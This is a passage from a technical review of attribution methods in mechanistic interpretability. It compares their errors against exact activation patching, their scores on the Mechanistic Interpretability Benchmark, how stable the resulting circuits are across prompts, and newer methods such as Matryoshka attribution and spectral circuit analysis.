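The errors that remain on factual completion are hard to explain. Given enough steps, moving a single head along its path should recover the exact patching effect. In the three models where both methods ran, integrated gradients and the five-step correction agree to within half a percentage point, but both differ from the patching result by 32% to 64%. On the John-and-Mary task in Pythia-410M, raising the number of integration steps from 10 to 35 increased the error slightly, from 17.3% to 18.5%. Since the two methods agree with each other but not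 with patching, much of the error probably does not come from linearisation. Both methods may be missing the same sharp jump, or the scores and the patches may not measure quite the same thing. Zhang and Wang do not discuss the discrepancy.

Zhang and Wang measure compute in backward passes per head: one for the plain method, two for the one-step correction, and ten each for the five-step correction and integrated gradients. This measure understates the difference between the plain method and integrated gradients, because one plain pass covers every head, while integrated gradients needs ten passes for each head, or 10,240 per prompt for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task. They did not run integrated gradients on the largest models, where the one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours.

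Exact patching needs only 1,024 forward passes per prompt, roughly a thirtieth of the computation that integrated gradients takes.

The error measure also covers only heads that truly matter, so it does not show when a method gives high scores to irrelevant ones. To check for this, Zhang and Wang measured what share of the true top five heads each method placed in its own top five. On Greater-Than in GPT-2, the share was 70% for plain attribution patching, 73% for integrated gradients, 83% for the five-step correction and 68% for GIM.

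### What a few exact patches save

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, the October 2026 follow-up by Zhang, Zheng and Wang, compares its method with a simple baseline that uses the same total running time, including all measurements and fitting, to patch the top-scoring neurons exactly. Compared with this baseline, shifting the estimates for unpatched neurons by the median error of a small sample reduced the error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B.

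The saving in time depends on the task and on how much accuracy a researcher needs. With a target error of 1% of the total effect in Gemma, the three tasks came out differently:

- On the John-and-Mary task, the correction met the target in 2.1 seconds per layer. The rival needed 2,416 patches and 16.4 seconds.
- On subject–verb agreement, 32 exact patches were enough and took 0.43 seconds, while the correction took 1.25.
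- On factual completion, the correction stopped at 1.20% and missed the target. The rival met it after 5,664 patches and 21.8 seconds.

The sample has to represent the neurons left unpatched. When the median error came from the top-scoring neurons instead, the shift increased the error in eight of nine settings.

Reusing measurements across prompts is worthwhile only in long studies. Using them to correct the average effects broke even after a projected 500 to 2,700 prompts in the cases where it helped. Using them to learn which heads to patch on later prompts broke even after 1,900 to 24,000 prompts, when it did so at all. This second use was also unreliable. Over a projected 10,000 prompts, with 16 patches on each, it reduced the error on the John-and-Mary task by 12% in Qwen3-8B but increased it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B. A study with a few hundred prompts would do better to patch more heads.

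The paper evaluates isolated effects only, and it warns that a low error on these does not imply a faithful circuit.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The main circuit test is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, on which Edin and colleagues evaluated GIM. It has twelve combinations of model and task. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks are John-and-Mary, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions. For each combination, the evaluation works as follows:

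1. Rank all the nodes, or all the edges, by score.
2. Keep a fraction of them from the top of the list, and give the rest their values from a second prompt.
3. Measure d, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the second prompt's answer.
4. Compute the circuit's faithfulness, (d − d₀)/(d₁ − d₀), where d₁ is the value for the full model and d₀ is the value with nothing kept.
5. Repeat for ten fractions from 0.1% to 100%.

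If d₁ = 4 and d₀ = −2, a circuit with d = 1 has a faithfulness of 0.5, and one with d = 10 has a faithfulness of 2. The performance ratio is the area under the resulting curve.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) identifies two flaws in the performance ratio. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so a circuit that exaggerates the answer at one size can offset a circuit that fails at another. The area also depends mostly on large circuits, since fractions from 50% to 100% account for half of it and all fractions below 1% account for less than a hundredth.

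For the same reason, a random ranking scores about 0.25. Its faithfulness stays near 0 until half the components are present and then rises to 1, so the area under the curve is a triangle of ½ × ½ × 1. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, and scores above 1 mean the circuits exaggerate the model's preference.

Arora and colleagues therefore add a measure called compactness. They compute it from the share of prompts on which the circuit still scores the correct answer above the incorrect one, and they plot circuit size on a logarithmic scale to give small circuits more weight.

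### How the gradient methods rank

The table gives averages over the twelve combinations for rankings of nodes (here, attention heads, MLP blocks and the input). The averages come from Arora and colleagues' measurements on the benchmark's validation set.

| Method | Backward passes per example | Performance ratio | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP, attention frozen | 1 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
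| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 5 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 10 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 30 | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Expected gradients | 1 | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| GIM | 1 | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 1 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Gradient × input scored 0.25 or 0.26, no better than chance, on five of the twelve model-task combinations, including the John-and-Mary task in three of the four models. Most of its average lead over a random ranking comes from two results in Gemma, 1.22 on science questions and 0.90 on multiple choice.

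Ten integration steps fix most of this. Five are too few, and thirty do no better than ten. On the John-and-Mary task in Qwen, integrated gradients scored 0.25 with five steps and 1.37 with ten. Hanna and colleagues found that using more than two steps made little difference to edge rankings in GPT-2 Small, but that result does not carry over to node rankings in other models.

Expected gradients achieves the same quality with a tenth of the computation. It takes the gradient at one random point on the path for each example and approximates the integral by averaging over examples. For anyone who already averages over a dataset, it seems to offer the best trade-off between quality and computation among the gradient methods in the table.

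LRP's results depend on how its rules treat attention. RelP improves from 0.72 to 0.85 when ordinary gradients flow through the attention pattern, and AttnLRP, which halves the gradient at each attention product, reaches 1.32. The methods rank attention heads in largely the same order and differ mostly on MLP blocks.

In the earlier results of Edin and colleagues, GIM did much better on edges than EAP-IG and plain edge attribution patching. Zhang and Wang tested their five-step Hessian correction on edges in six of the combinations, and it beat EAP-IG on both performance ratio and model distance in five. But each edge needed its own correction, which takes more computation than patching the edge exactly.

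### Learning the ranking directly

Matryoshka attribution trains its scores instead of computing them from a formula. Every component starts with the same score. At each training step, the program picks a random circuit size, keeps the components with the highest scores mostly intact, and blends the others towards their values on the second prompt. It then adjusts the scores by gradient descent to favor the correct answer. Arora and colleagues prove that the first step gives, on average, a reweighted form of integrated gradients. Later steps account for the other components already present, which no single-pass score can do.

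The improvement comes from the training, since a version without it scored 1.33, about the same as integrated gradients. For edges, the trained version averaged 6.59 on the validation set. When Arora and colleagues wrote, it scored 5.6 on the benchmark's official leaderboard, and the next entry scored 1.95.

A score of 6.59 means the circuits exaggerate the model's preference more than sixfold, so they do not reproduce its behaviour. The method is also trained on the same logit difference that the benchmark measures. On edge compactness, the standard version scored 0.83, below EAP-IG's 0.93, although sampling small circuits more often during training closed most of the gap. The method is clearly the best at finding components that support an answer and leaving out those that oppose it, but it has only a slight advantage at finding small circuits that still give the right answer.

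### Why GIM does well on circuits and badly on heads

GIM is near the top of the benchmark, but on single heads it was significantly worse than plain attribution patching in twelve of the thirteen combinations that Zhang and Wang tested. The two results are compatible because a circuit test makes thousands of changes at once, while a component test makes only one. GIM is designed to estimate joint effects, even though this makes its estimates of individual effects less accurate.

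Exact patching has no error on a component test by definition, but a method that matched its results perfectly could still score below GIM on the benchmark. When Arora and colleagues ranked nodes by the exact effect of corrupting each one alone, the average performance ratio on the validation set was about 1.15, compared with 1.31 for GIM.

Most of that gap comes from the John-and-Mary task, in which backup heads take over from heads that a researcher removes. Exact patching scored 0.42 on that task in Llama, and GIM scored 1.80. Exact patching did better than GIM on four of the twelve combinations.

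GIM misranks single heads as well as getting the scale of their effects wrong. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found that GIM's top five heads included 75% of the true top five, compared with 88% for plain attribution patching. For factual completion in Llama, the figures were 24% and 46%. However, in another of their tables, the two methods' rank correlations match to three decimal places on two tasks, which is hard to reconcile with these differences.

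GIM can also look better on a component test that treats all heads alike. On 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, its error was 2.6%, compared with 4.4% for plain attribution patching and 1.0% for the one-step Hessian correction. Most heads in this test have small effects, whereas the fourteen-pair table covers the five that matter most.

### How stable the circuits are

We learn little about how a model performs a task from a circuit that changes with every prompt. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how much circuits vary between prompts, using EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the top 10% of nodes as that prompt's circuit. They built a task circuit from the nodes that appeared in at least half of these circuits, and calculated how much of each prompt's circuit it covered.

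Median coverage was 88.6% for EAP-IG and 78.4% for RelP when the nodes were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but only 3.9% for EAP-IG and 4.5% for RelP when the nodes were individual neurons.

The coarser circuits contain much the same components for every task, which makes their stability less impressive. Ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. For RelP the difference was 5.4 points. In the two Gemma models, more than 93% of the nodes in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, even though few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt.

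In Li and Subramani's experiments, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. They measured overlap by dividing the number of nodes that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. With heads and MLP blocks as nodes, the overlap was 0.23 between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, and 0.56 between the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Circuits of equal size would share about 37% of their nodes in the first case and 72% in the second. A circuit that passes a faithfulness test may therefore not be the only one that would.

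The settings of a single method also matter. Zhang and Wang cite a 2026 variance analysis in which Méloux, Peyrard and Portet found that EAP-IG is unstable when the prompts and hyperparameters vary.

### Finding circuits without a second prompt

One possible source of instability is the choice of corrupted prompt. *Beyond Patching*, from November 2026, proposes to avoid it with a method called spectral circuit analysis, which uses paraphrases instead:

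1. Write several paraphrases of each prompt, compute the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights for each, and average over the paraphrases.
2. For the attention weights and the MLP weights of each layer, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of the gradients.
3. Score each component by the share of those directions that falls on its own weights, multiplied by how consistently the layer's gradients point the same way from prompt to prompt.

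Averaging over paraphrases should cancel the effects of wording and leave the effects of the task. The paper reports results comparable to or better than those of the edge attribution patching family on twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 Small, it reports that the ten top-ranked heads are all among the known heads. Comparing the same directions across tasks suggests that early attention layers serve most tasks, while late layers contain circuits for narrower families of tasks.

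The method finds components without a second prompt, but evaluating it still requires one. To test a ranking, the researchers replace the top components' values with corrupted ones and measure how quickly the behaviour breaks down. This tests whether the components are necessary, not whether they are sufficient. The scores are never negative, so they cannot distinguish components that support the answer from those that oppose it. The highest-scoring methods on the benchmark gain most from making this distinction. Both models tested are small, and it is not yet known whether the method works on larger ones.

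### Patching as a reference

All of these comparisons measure error against patching, whose results depend on the researcher's choices, such as which replacement activations to use. The measured error of an attribution method therefore depends on those choices too. For attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and Wang found that plain attribution patching had a median error of 7.4% when the second prompt contained a random token, 16.1% when the replacement activations came from an unrelated prompt, and 18.3% when they were zero.

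The output metric has a smaller effect on the error. For 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the error was 33.3% for the correct token's logit, 38.9% for a difference between two logits and 40.9% for the log-probability.

Whether exact patching is a useful reference can depend on the direction of patching. The exact patching ranking that scored about 1.15 on the benchmark came from putting corrupted values into a clean run. When Arora and colleagues instead put clean values into a corrupted run, the average score fell to 0.28, barely above chance. Both rankings used exact measurements on the same models and tasks. The score probably fell because these behaviours need many components at once, so restoring only one has almost no effect.
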